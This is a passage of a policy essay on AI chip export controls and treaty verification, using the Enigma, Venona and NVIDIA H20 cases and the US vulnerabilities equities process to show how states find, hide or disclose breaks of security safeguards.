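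A state can also hint at a break without demonstrating it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures meant to make competitors spend money countering something they only partly understand. Vagueness weakens a threat, as Gartzke and Lindsay argue, but it does no harm to a state that only wants to spread doubt.

### The accusation against NVIDIA in 2025

Beijing has already tried to cast doubt on American chips in public. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a processor NVIDIA designed for China to stay within American export limits. Washington had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to let them resume only weeks before the summons. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described NVIDIA's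 tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

This was an accusation, not a demonstrated break. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it alleged a hidden function in the chip, whereas a break defeats a known function. Beijing may have believed the allegation, wanted to help Huawei and other domestic chip makers, or both.

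The episode makes it look less likely that a state would deliberately reveal a break, because Beijing got some of the same political effect without giving up any capability. But an accusation without evidence mostly influences companies that already have to listen to the regulator. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept seeking NVIDIA's chips that year. To persuade governments like those, a state would probably need a demonstration.

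### Why a state might hide someone else's violation

A verifying state that discovers a break might stay silent rather than announce it and punish the bound state. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) explains why, using a model with three states. An enforcer can see violations, state A may violate the rules, and state B can't see what A does and has to decide whether to keep complying.

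To illustrate the model, suppose B values each state's compliance at 4, gains 2 from violating, and gains another 4 from violating if A has also violated, because B can then defend itself. If B knows that A complies, B gets 8 by complying and 6 by violating, so it complies. If B knows that A violates, B gets 4 by complying and 6 by violating, so it violates.

If the enforcer announces nothing, B has to guess. Let *p* be the chance that A gains too little from a violation to attempt one, and *q* the chance that the enforcer has enough leverage to make a violator back down. An enforcer with leverage would have announced the violation and ended it. Silence therefore means either that A complied, with probability *p*, or that A violated and the enforcer could do nothing about it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A wrong guess costs B 2 either way, so B complies if

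*p* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *q* is one half, B keeps complying as long as *p* is above one third. The enforcer then does best to hide a violation that it can't reverse, since announcing it would turn one violator into two. Carnegie and Carson give two reasons B might follow A. The violation may threaten B directly, or it may show B that breaking the rules is more common and less shameful than B had thought.

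They tested this on secret nuclear weapons programmes after the norm against proliferation took shape in the late 1960s. Thirteen cases met their criteria. They used declassified American documents to code whether officials expected the violator to yield to pressure, how likely other states were to follow, and whether the United States revealed what it knew.

| | Violator likely to yield | Violator unlikely to yield |
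|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others follow | Algeria, Libya: revealed | Brazil, Argentina: revealed |
| High risk that others follow | North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea: revealed | Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa: hidden |

Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon and could not be pressured into giving it up. US officials feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or a Soviet guarantee, and that countries further away would refuse to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding to keep the programme quiet. The *New York Times* reported on the programme the next year, but officials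 still hoped to leave enough doubt to restrain other states.

All thirteen cases fit the theory, though Carnegie and Carson say that Pakistan's had more than one sufficient explanation. The perfect fit is slightly weaker evidence because the same researchers coded both the conditions and the outcomes. The documents are better evidence than the count because they show officials giving the reasons that the theory predicts.

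The rate of five hidden cases out of thirteen can't be applied to chips. Carnegie and Carson had to leave out Yugoslavia because the American documents are still classified, and they could not list any violation that remains entirely secret. They also counted private warnings to other governments as revealing, so the public may not have learned of all the other eight cases at the time.

Under an AI treaty, other member states could play the part of B, as could the verifying state's own AI companies, which would press to be released from the limits. The verifying state would be more exposed than the United States was in 1969, because the United States already had a large arsenal and could tolerate one more nuclear power. A state that has held back its own AI development because of a treaty is itself the victim of a violation, and might secretly stop holding back.

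Under export controls, smugglers are the people likely to copy a break. Announcing it would tell them that the safeguard can be beaten, and perhaps how. The verifying state would therefore want to repair the flaw before saying anything, and a flaw in the circuits might never be repaired.

### Protecting the source

States also hide what they know because revealing it would show how they found out, as with Venona, the American decryption of Soviet intelligence messages. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). It arises when publishing evidence would help expose a violator but would also let others adapt in ways that harm the state that published it.

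Their examples show what adapting involves. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the chance to return to the sites and scatter the evidence. In 1962 the United States gained much support by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but an internal American memo the next year complained that the Soviets now knew "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States kept secret clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about its nuclear programme.

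Both works use Pakistan as an example, one of the fear of imitation and the other of the protection of sources. Both motives could have mattered, and we can't tell from this case how much each did.

Scrubbing, the intelligence services' term for removing sensitive details before publication, often fails. Carnegie and Carson point out that others may need those details to check the claim or act on it. Others also discount conclusions published without evidence, because the state has an interest in being believed. Sharing the full evidence with a few trusted allies protects the source better, but those allies may not have enough votes. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the support of Ghana and Estonia.

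The harm done by revealing a chip break depends on how the verifying state found it. A source inside the laboratory that made the forgeries could go to prison or worse. If the verifying state revealed an intercepted message, the bound state would change its communications. Revealing evidence from the safeguard's own records, such as one key responding from two places, would endanger no one, but the forgers would learn which mistake to correct. The verifying state could safely cite an academic paper that describes the flaw, but the paper wouldn't prove that anyone had used it.

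### A confidential third party

Carnegie and Carson propose that international organisations receive such evidence in confidence. The organisation would store it securely, limit who can see it, and have its own experts compare it with other information. It would then publish its conclusions without the sensitive details. Members can believe the conclusions because the organisation has less at stake than the state that supplied the evidence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control, but acknowledges the risks to both the agencies that share it and the bodies that receive it.

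The United States, for example, supported the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal but resisted giving it classified evidence. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

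The book's chapter *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020) also studies the IAEA, using new data on what states disclosed to the agency and the full set of proliferation cases. It finds that after reforms made the agency better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing follows closely from the argument. The fall in facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality, because the Cold War ended around the time of the reforms and changed many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

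The remedy would work better under a treaty on AI chips than under export controls. A treaty body could examine a suspicious key or a tip about a data centre, then send its own inspectors and publish their findings without mentioning the tip. Export controls have no common body, and the United States often doesn't need to convince anyone, because it can refuse a licence or stop a shipment without publishing its evidence.

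Security would be a bigger problem for chips than for most of the subjects Carnegie and Carson studied. One official told them that members of his organisation expected a few states known for computer espionage to breach some of its systems. He still thought the arrangement worthwhile because it kept everyone else out. In a dispute over chips, the suspected state could well be one of those few. Even with confidentiality, each government would still choose what to submit, and governments rarely volunteer evidence against friendly states.

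### Known to one rival or known to everyone

If the verifying state secretly discovers a break, the bound state can go on believing that the break is still secret. The verifying state can ask the chip maker to fix the flaw in a routine firmware update, which the bound state may not be able to distinguish from bad luck. It can also leave the flaw open and use the forged reports to learn where the hidden chips are going. NVIDIA might also know about the break, and the Chip Security Act would have tampering reported to BIS, not to the public.

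The verifying state's silence can also lower the bound state's risk in using a break. In the die example with *b* = 1, fear of losing its good standing keeps the bound state from ever using a detectable break. But if the verifying state always closes a discovered break quietly and goes on treating the bound state as compliant, the bound state should use the break on any roll of 3 or more, as if it had no good standing to lose. If the verifying state does this half the time, the bound state should use the break on a roll of 5 or more. A verifying state that wants to deter breaks therefore has a reason to publish some of what it finds, even if that puts its sources at risk, or at least to punish in private.

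Once a break is public, the verifying state loses most of these options. Other governments and smugglers know that the safeguard failed, legislators demand a response, and the bound state can no longer pass off its old reports as true. Carnegie and Carson note that secrecy does gradual harm in the nuclear case. Once states suspect that an enforcer hides violations, its silence reassures them less, even in years when it has nothing to hide.

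## How wartime codebreakers hid their success

A codebreaking service that reads an enemy's messages is in much the same position as a state that has secretly defeated a chip safeguard, and Axelrod took some of his examples from broken ciphers. Governments have since opened many of the files, including those of the side whose cipher was broken, so we can see how both sides reasoned.

### The Zimmermann telegram

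In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, intercepted and read his telegram. Britain badly wanted the Americans in the war, but showing them the telegram could reveal how Britain had got it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* lists three problems: Britain had to keep the Germans from learning that it had broken their codes, keep the Americans from learning that it was monitoring their diplomatic cable, which Germany had used to send the message, and convince the Americans that the telegram was genuine.

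Britain solved all three problems with a second copy of the telegram. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City in an older code, which Britain was willing to give up. British intelligence bribed an employee of a telegraph company in Mexico to hand over that version, then told the Americans enough about the code that they could find the message in the company's American records and check it themselves. Both governments said publicly that an agent had stolen a decoded copy in Mexico. The Mexican copy served as a cover source, a plausible origin for the information that an opponent will believe instead of suspecting the real one.

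Even so, the British waited more than two weeks, according to the Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, hoping that Germany's submarine campaign would bring the United States into the war without the telegram. They gave it to the American ambassador on 22 February. President Wilson received it on the 24th, according to *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017). Some Americans thought it was fake until Zimmermann admitted writing it. Congress declared war on 6 April.

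The cover story held, but leaked documents exposed Room 40's secret ten years later. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, has released a history of the leak, *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960). In 1925 an American lawyer got access in London to a file of more than 10,000 Room 40 decrypts. He took several hundred out of the country and gave them to the German government in 1927 during a lawsuit. Within weeks the German army and foreign ministry began urgent work on their ciphers. The NSA's historian counts the plugboard version of Enigma, which Britain had to break in the next war, among the leak's direct results.

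### The Arcos raid

Britain gave away another source in 1927, this time deliberately. In May the police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London that officials regarded as a front for espionage. The government wanted to justify breaking off relations with Moscow but had found little useful evidence in the raid, so it published Soviet telegrams that its codebreakers had deciphered. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, admitted that the telegrams had not come from the raid, which left Moscow in little doubt that Britain had deciphered them.

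Until then, Soviet diplomats had disguised their coded messages by adding numbers from a table that they used repeatedly. They switched to one-time pads, according to Chris Intel Corner (2011), a blog on the history of codebreaking. These are sheets of random numbers that sender and receiver use once and then destroy, and nobody can break the cipher if its users follow the rules. *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927*, by University of Warwick archivists, calls the publication "counter-productive". Britain could not read high-grade Soviet messages again until the end of the Second World War.

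Britain risked a source both times, but in 1917 it stood to gain a major ally and arranged a cover story first. In 1927 it used no cover story and gained a stronger argument for something it could have done anyway. A verifying state would repeat the 1927 mistake if it justified new chip sanctions by publishing forged location reports with notes on how it had spotted them.

### Ultra

Ultra was the Allied name in the Second World War for intelligence from high-grade German ciphers, especially Enigma. The Enigma machine scrambled each letter using rotors and a plugboard. Operators changed its settings, called the "key", every day, so the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England had to keep solving new ones. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 alone they worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval ones, and solved the keys for over half.

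Intelligence on that scale was useful only if commanders acted on it, but any action could reveal the source. The security regulations, now released by the NSA, warned that a captured document, a talkative prisoner or "any ill-considered action" based on a decrypt could make the Germans suspicious. The Germans would then change their ciphers, and the Allies would lose this intelligence on every front.

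Allied rules limited who could know about the decrypted messages, how they could discuss them and how they could act on them. Special Liaison Units at each headquarters handled the messages and passed them only to officers on an authorised list, according to a US Army report reproduced on ibiblio. An order from Eisenhower's command, released by the NSA, told officers to assume that the enemy heard every radio telephone conversation. They had to disguise the information so well that nobody could deduce its source, and were preferably to write a script beforehand and keep to it.

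When the Allies acted on decoded messages, they needed the enemy to believe that the information had come from somewhere else. Before attacking a supply convoy bound for Rommel's army in North Africa, or a U-boat at sea, they usually had an aircraft fly over it so that the aircraft would seem to have found it. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, an article that the NSA kept secret until 2007, thinks this hid the source fairly well, except in attacks on places where U-boats met to refuel.

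The Allies also used cover names for the source, such as BONIFACE, which sounds like a spy and which Churchill preferred, according to ibiblio. But Meyer found that commanders wouldn't trust reports that seemed to come from agents. The Allies had to tell them that the source was Enigma, so more people learned the secret. Meyer puts the staff of the two American codebreaking centres alone at 13,000.

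The secret became widely known only in the 1970s. In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer who had helped distribute the decrypts, published *The Ultra Secret*, which the Army Heritage Center Foundation's *Cryptology-ULTRA* lists as the first major revelation. Thousands of people had kept the secret from the public for almost thirty years after the war. German files show that they were less successful at keeping it from the Germans during the war.

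### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. In it, Churchill knew the Luftwaffe would bomb Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 and did nothing, because a defence would have shown that Britain was reading Enigma. In *Myth*, McIver (2002) traces the story to Winterbotham's book and two others that followed it. Winterbotham said he had telephoned Downing Street on the afternoon of the raid to say that Coventry was the target.

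Historians reply that nobody in London had put the warnings together. Decrypts of 12 November revealed that a big raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but not where (International Churchill Society, 2013). Another decrypt that day named Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham but did not mention Moonlight Sonata. Air Ministry files cited by the Society indicate that on the morning before the raid the ministry still expected an attack on London. R. V. Jones, a scientist who received the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, said that no message like the one Winterbotham described had arrived. He remembered travelling home that evening wondering where the bombs would fall.

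The society exists to honour Churchill, so it isn't neutral, but its case rests on documents in a public archive and on Jones's testimony, while the story rests on one man's memory more than thirty years later. The story still circulates, and the *Coventry Telegraph* printed a rebuttal in November 2025. The story shouldn't count as evidence that governments will accept the loss of a city to protect a source. The sacrifices we can document are smaller, such as making extra flights to stage a sighting or, later in the United States, leaving spies unprosecuted.

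### Why the Germans cleared Enigma

The German inquiries into Enigma are the closest record we have of how an organisation assesses a device it trusts after someone has broken it. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, requested the most revealing inquiry. By September 1941 the British were reading U-boat messages 41 hours after transmission, and by October they had cut the delay to 26 hours, thanks partly to a machine and papers they had seized from U-110 in May without the Germans' knowledge. Dönitz noticed that convoys were evading his patrol lines. When a British submarine surprised two of his boats at a remote refuelling point, he told the Naval War Staff that the cause must be either a compromised cipher or treason.

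The staff reported on 24 October. The Naval Submarine League, in a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, describes the four incidents they examined:

| What looked suspicious | How the staff explained it |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September showed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there. | The boats had radioed their positions west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker en route. |
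| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point in the Cape Verde Islands on 27 September. | One submarine was hardly a trap. It was probably scouting likely refuelling places. |
| The British had captured U-570 and the supply ship *Gedania*, perhaps with cipher material. | Both crews had had time to destroy the most important code books. |
| A British order of 17 September routed ships as if the British knew the U-boats' patrol areas. | Sightings, air reconnaissance, radio direction-finding and good staff work could account for it. |

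Each explanation was reasonable, and the staff seem to have been right about the code books on U-570, but U-110 was the capture that mattered. Their main error was explaining the incidents one at a time. Suppose each incident was three times as likely if the British were reading the messages as if they weren't. An officer who starts at odds of 20 to 1 against a break and considers one incident is still at about 7 to 1 against. Considering all four together multiplies the odds of a break by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which makes them about 4 to 1 in favor. The incidents weren't fully independent, so the real shift would be smaller, but it would still have justified more than reassurance.

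The inquiry helped the navy by accident. The navy was already planning a new U-boat cipher, Triton, and the staff's worries about captures made the change more urgent. The staff also limited access to the cipher. The British could not read Triton until December 1942. The navy therefore closed the break for most of a year while believing there had been none, much as a routine firmware update might close a break in a chip.

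#### Evidence the Germans already had

The navy's investigators did not know that the German army had found decrypts of its own messages in Poland after conquering it in 1939. Captured senior Polish officers said Poland had broken Enigma, but they couldn't explain how, and the young mathematicians who had done the work had escaped. German cryptographers guessed that the cause was careless operators or a flaw in the way operators sent each message's setting. They changed that procedure, raised the number of letter pairs swapped on the plugboard from six to ten, and stopped investigating. When two more Polish officers confirmed the story a few years later, the Germans concluded that the codebreaking had stopped long ago.

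According to Meyer, the navy apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts. In August 1943 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, passed on a report from the agent it considered its best in Washington, who held a high position in the US Navy Department. The agent said that the Allies were currently reading orders to U-boats. The navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason. The armed forces' own cipher experts didn't see the report, because a 1940 directive from Hitler restricted secrets to those who needed them. Germany's best evidence was spread over several offices that did not share it.

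The experts also missed the habits and stock phrases that Bletchley Park relied on, because the services didn't let them monitor real German messages and they assessed Enigma as if operators used it perfectly. They thought an attack would need an enormous amount of machinery, and found it hard to believe that anyone had built it. In 1944 the navy told a lieutenant named Frowein to attack the machine, and within a few months he showed that someone who could guess 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy then ordered changes to the rotors, but too late to matter. The manufacturer had been ready to produce another improvement, a rotor with adjustable notches, in February 1943, but officials delayed the decision because they still thought Enigma was secure.

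#### Suspicion without discovery

Historians differ on how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff, in *Search for Security*, argues that the naval investigators used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious warning signs. Meyer distrusts German officials' postwar statements and looks at their wartime actions. From 1943 they removed identifying marks from their messages, divided traffic among many more keys, and sent important orders by landline or courier. In his view, they acted as if they knew about a large mechanised attack on Enigma but thought traitors had given away the keys. Both historians agree that the Germans never found out that the machine itself was insecure, and Meyer points out that simple changes to it would have made its messages unreadable to the codebreakers.

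The Germans came to suspect their ciphers more because of leaks and captures than because of technical analysis. Besides Enigma, Germany used two cipher machines for teleprinters, which the Allies nicknamed Sturgeon and Tunny. After losing a Sturgeon machine in North Africa, the Germans banned secret messages on it, although Meyer says that the Allies weren't reading it. The Germans trusted Tunny completely while the Allies were reading it in bulk. Fewer than 50 codebreakers worked on Tunny, all at Bletchley Park, and Meyer thinks that probably fewer than 100 people knew what the decrypts contained. No word of this reached the Germans, whereas the news that the Allies were reading Enigma leaked repeatedly. This is the best evidence in the record that sharing a secret with few people protects it better than imposing strict rules on many.

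The Allies were also slow to see that their own ciphers had been broken. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *The Enigma Traitors*, the British replaced Naval Cypher No. 3, which they used for convoys, only when the evidence that it was compromised had become too blatant to ignore. According to ibiblio's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, officers feared a compromise in February 1943 and established it in May, and the cipher was replaced in June. The Allies had an advantage that Dönitz lacked because they were reading Enigma. American analysts searched decrypted German messages for information that must have come from Allied dispatches, and ibiblio reproduces their list. The Allies also set up teams to attack their own ciphers, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*.

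### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway

In June 1942 the US Navy defeated the Japanese fleet near Midway after reading parts of JN-25, Japan's main naval code. On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known of the Japanese plan in advance. Its correspondent, Stanley Johnston, cited "reliable sources in naval intelligence", and newspapers in New York and Washington reprinted the story, according to Courthouse News. The article didn't mention codebreaking, but the National Security Archive's *Secrecy and Leaks* (2017) explains that a careful reader in Tokyo could have guessed, and that Japan's continued use of JN-25 depended on nobody guessing.

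Roosevelt's government made things worse for the Navy by trying to prosecute. To get an indictment, prosecutors had to show a grand jury why the story was harmful, which meant discussing the code. The Navy withheld its testimony, and in August the jurors refused to indict. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporters Committee and historians win bid to unseal grand jury transcripts*, this is the only time the United States has tried to prosecute a major newspaper under the Espionage Act for publishing leaked secrets. There is no good evidence that the Japanese noticed the article or the case. A published hint can evidently go unused even when the victim has every reason to look for it, though this was largely luck that the Navy could not have counted on.

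### Venona

The Soviet Union adopted one-time pads after Arcos, but a mistake in producing them later made some messages readable. During the Second World War, Soviet officials reused some of the sheets, and American codebreakers exploited the repetition in the Venona project. Over 37 years, they decrypted and translated about 3,000 messages, some of which identified Soviet spies in the United States and Britain.

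The FBI could not take the decrypts to court without revealing them. Agents instead used them as what Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, calls "starter kits" for investigations that would find other evidence. This worked against Julius Rosenberg and Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic secrets, but not against Theodore Hall, a physicist who had also worked on the bomb and whom prosecutors never charged. The Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold* reports that scores of other spies escaped prosecution because officials valued the secret more than the convictions.

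The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* calls that explanation a cover story and cites a 1956 FBI report. The messages would also have been hard to use in court, since many were fragments that referred to people only by code names. Secrecy was probably one of several reasons for the lack of prosecutions, and we can't tell how many cases it explains.

The secrecy also failed to keep Venona from the Soviet government, which knew about it by the end of the 1940s. William Weisband, a linguist at the Army's codebreaking centre and a Soviet agent, told Moscow about the work. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviets, learned of it officially. Weisband served a year in prison for ignoring a grand jury summons, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The US government did not disclose Venona to the public until July 1995.

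A verifying state that has found a chip break could fall into the same trap, staying silent and leaving violations unpunished to protect a source that the bound state already knows about. Venona still had some value after it leaked, because Moscow could change its ciphers but not the messages it had already sent, which the Americans kept working on until 1980. Old location reports might have similar value to a verifying state that learns how to recognise the forged ones.

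### From ciphers to chips

Germany had strong motives and many clues but failed to discover that Enigma had been broken, which suggests that a break of a chip safeguard could also stay hidden for a long time. But a wartime cipher differs from a peacetime chip safeguard in several ways, some of which make discovery more likely and others less.

Some differences from the wartime cases make a chip break harder to discover. Dönitz had clues because he was losing boats and missing convoys. A verifying state sees no losses when a bound state moves chips, so it has less reason to order an inquiry. The Allies also had to act against the Germans to benefit from Ultra, and they needed an innocent explanation for each attack on a convoy. A bound state that has broken a safeguard only has to run its computers to benefit. If it held a stolen master key, its secret would also be closer to Tunny than to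 Enigma.

Other differences make discovery easier. Enigma's defenders were a few officials who mostly checked their own work, whereas anyone can buy a GPU, and academic researchers make their reputations by breaking such products and publishing the method. Frowein needed only a few months once somebody told him to try. A chip regime would have people like him working from the start, and audits of real reports would avoid the mistake of assuming perfect use. People are also less likely to keep a secret for a company's profit than for a war against Hitler. Employees of an AI company change jobs and sometimes countries, and some might think the public ought to know.

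How much the researchers would help depends on what the verifying state does with their findings. After finding the Polish decrypts, the German army fixed what it thought was the weakness and assumed the problem was over. A chip maker would be doing the same if it patched its firmware after a paper came out but didn't recheck the old reports.

The verifying state's own espionage is probably the better way to discover a break. Britain and the United States learned from decrypted German messages that the Germans were reading their convoy cipher, and they changed other ciphers after capturing a German listening unit in North Africa. The United States today has much better intelligence on China than Dönitz had on Britain, and in this respect it resembles the wartime Allies more than the Germans. But an Abwehr agent correctly reported that the Allies had broken German naval ciphers, and the navy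 didn't act on the report. The verifying state would also have to believe its intelligence, and officials who have spent years defending a safeguard to Congress may not be the right people to judge it.

As with the nuclear cases, none of this gives a rate, because historians cannot count the breaks whose files stayed closed.

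## How governments decide whether to keep or report a flaw

Wartime services decided case by case whether a secret was worth risking. With software flaws, governments face the choice so often that a few have written a procedure for it, called an equities review ("equities" is Washington jargon for the interests each agency has at stake). The review weighs keeping a flaw for intelligence use against reporting it to the product's maker for repair. It covers zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A zero-day that a government finds or buys and decides not to report is called a retained flaw.

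### The American review, step by step

The American review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), dates from 2010, but the government kept it secret until 2014. That April, researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, denied this. To support the denial, it revealed the review and called it "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws. It didn't mention that agencies had not followed the review between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in those years, and only internally.

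The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter. Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the ODNI, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, also runs the secretariat. A flaw goes through these steps:

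1. An agency that learns of a new flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, experts from the agencies concerned try to settle it. If that fails, the board votes.
4. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
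5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again every year until it discloses the flaw, the flaw becomes public or the maker fixes it.

If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are already exploiting a retained flaw, the board has to reconsider at once. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling selected users how to protect themselves, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or informing the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

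The charter lists what agencies should consider. To judge the risk to users, they ask how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. To weigh the benefits of secrecy, they ask what intelligence the flaw would bring, whether they could get that intelligence another way, and whether disclosure would expose their methods. They also consider how industry and foreign governments would react on learning that the United States had known about the flaw.

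The charter doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw, because it can't trace all the machines in which other companies have embedded its code. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, two former intelligence employees, called the system "broken" because they thought it put the United States at a disadvantage against its adversaries, Fortune (2016) reported. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended keeping some flaws, writing that agencies need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

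The review doesn't cover flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government on similar terms, although the agency must report the exclusion to the board's chair. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to hold. Congress has put only one part of the charter into law, a duty to report on the process. The rest is policy, which a president can change as long as the administration tells the intelligence committees.

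### What the published figures leave out

The first official count appeared in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept in an earlier year and then reconsidered. The page lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it. It omits the number of flaws the board reviewed and the number it kept.

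The law requires such an appendix every year, going back to 2018, but the ODNI had released no others when Zero Day reported on this one. It seems not to have released one for any later year. The intelligence committees receive a classified version with more figures, including the number of flaws excluded from review. Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified version doesn't allow proper oversight.

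Before that, the public had only a percentage. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products "made or used in the United States". The rest included flaws that the makers had fixed before the NSA told them, and flaws that the NSA had kept secret for national security reasons.

The 91 per cent disclosure rate doesn't show how many flaws the government holds, because the total number reviewed is unknown. If the NSA reviewed 100 flaws a year, kept 9 and could use each for five years, it would hold about 45 at any time. If it reviewed 1,000 a year, it would hold about 450. The 2023 figures narrow this only a little. If the 29 new disclosures were 91 per cent of that year's new submissions, the board reviewed about 32 and kept about 3. At that rate, the 10 older flaws it also released would have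 taken more than three years to accumulate, so either it had kept more in earlier years or it released a large part of its stock in 2023.

The percentage also does not reflect how long the NSA holds a flaw before reporting it. A flaw that the agency exploits for five years and then reports counts the same as one it reports in the first week. Former officials told Reuters in 2015 that the agency often used flaws before reporting them. The percentage also gives valuable and minor flaws equal weight, so an agency could report dozens of weak flaws, keep the three best and still have a high rate.

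A low disclosure rate wouldn't prove that a government's review board was acting in bad faith. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) points out that if other people rarely find the same flaws, an honest board would seldom vote to disclose them, because keeping them secret would do little harm.

### The locked iPhone

The best-known flaw that didn't go through the review was one the FBI paid for in 2016. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and then died in a gunfight with the police. The FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c, but didn't have the passcode and feared that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger its other customers.

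The day before a hearing due on 22 March, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way in. A week later the department had the data and dropped the case. Reporters used remarks by the FBI's director, James Comey, to estimate the price at over $1.3 million, though Senator Dianne Feinstein later put it at $900,000. In April the FBI announced that it would not submit the method to the VEP, saying it had nothing to submit because it had bought the use of a tool but not the technical details of the flaw.

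In 2021 the *Washington Post* identified the seller as Azimuth Security, an Australian company. According to the *Post*, the method began with a flaw in code written by Mozilla, which Apple used to connect accessories to the phone. A month or two after the FBI got in, Mozilla fixed the flaw in a routine update, apparently without knowing that anyone had used it, and the method stopped working.

A bound state could buy a chip break on the same terms. It could then forge reports without knowing how the break worked, and its own review, if it had one, would have nothing to examine. It would also depend on a supplier that might sell the same break to smugglers or another government. Mozilla's fix is an example of the quiet closure that the discovery rate excludes. Apple at least knew that a way in existed, because the FBI had announced that it had one. A verifying state wouldn't get even that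 warning if a bound state broke its safeguard.

The case also shows that one part of a government may know little about what another part can break. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI unit working on the phone had been slow to consult a sister unit, whose chief knew of a vendor that had almost finished a method for breaking into it. A source inside a foreign state might therefore sincerely tell intelligence officers that the state has not broken a safeguard when it has.

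### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted NSA hacking tools online and offered to auction more. Most of the files dated from 2013. One tool exploited a flaw in firewalls made by the American company Cisco, and Cisco confirmed within days that the flaw was real and that it had not known about it. The NSA had therefore probably kept the flaw secret for at least three years. These firewalls protect American companies and government offices, so the flaw was the kind the VEP supposedly favours disclosing.

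The most damaging tool was EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over Windows computers across a network. Former NSA employees told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. At first it often crashed the target's computer, which might have given the operation away. The former employees said officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report, but kept it because it brought in so much intelligence. Whether the VEP board ever voted on it isn't public.

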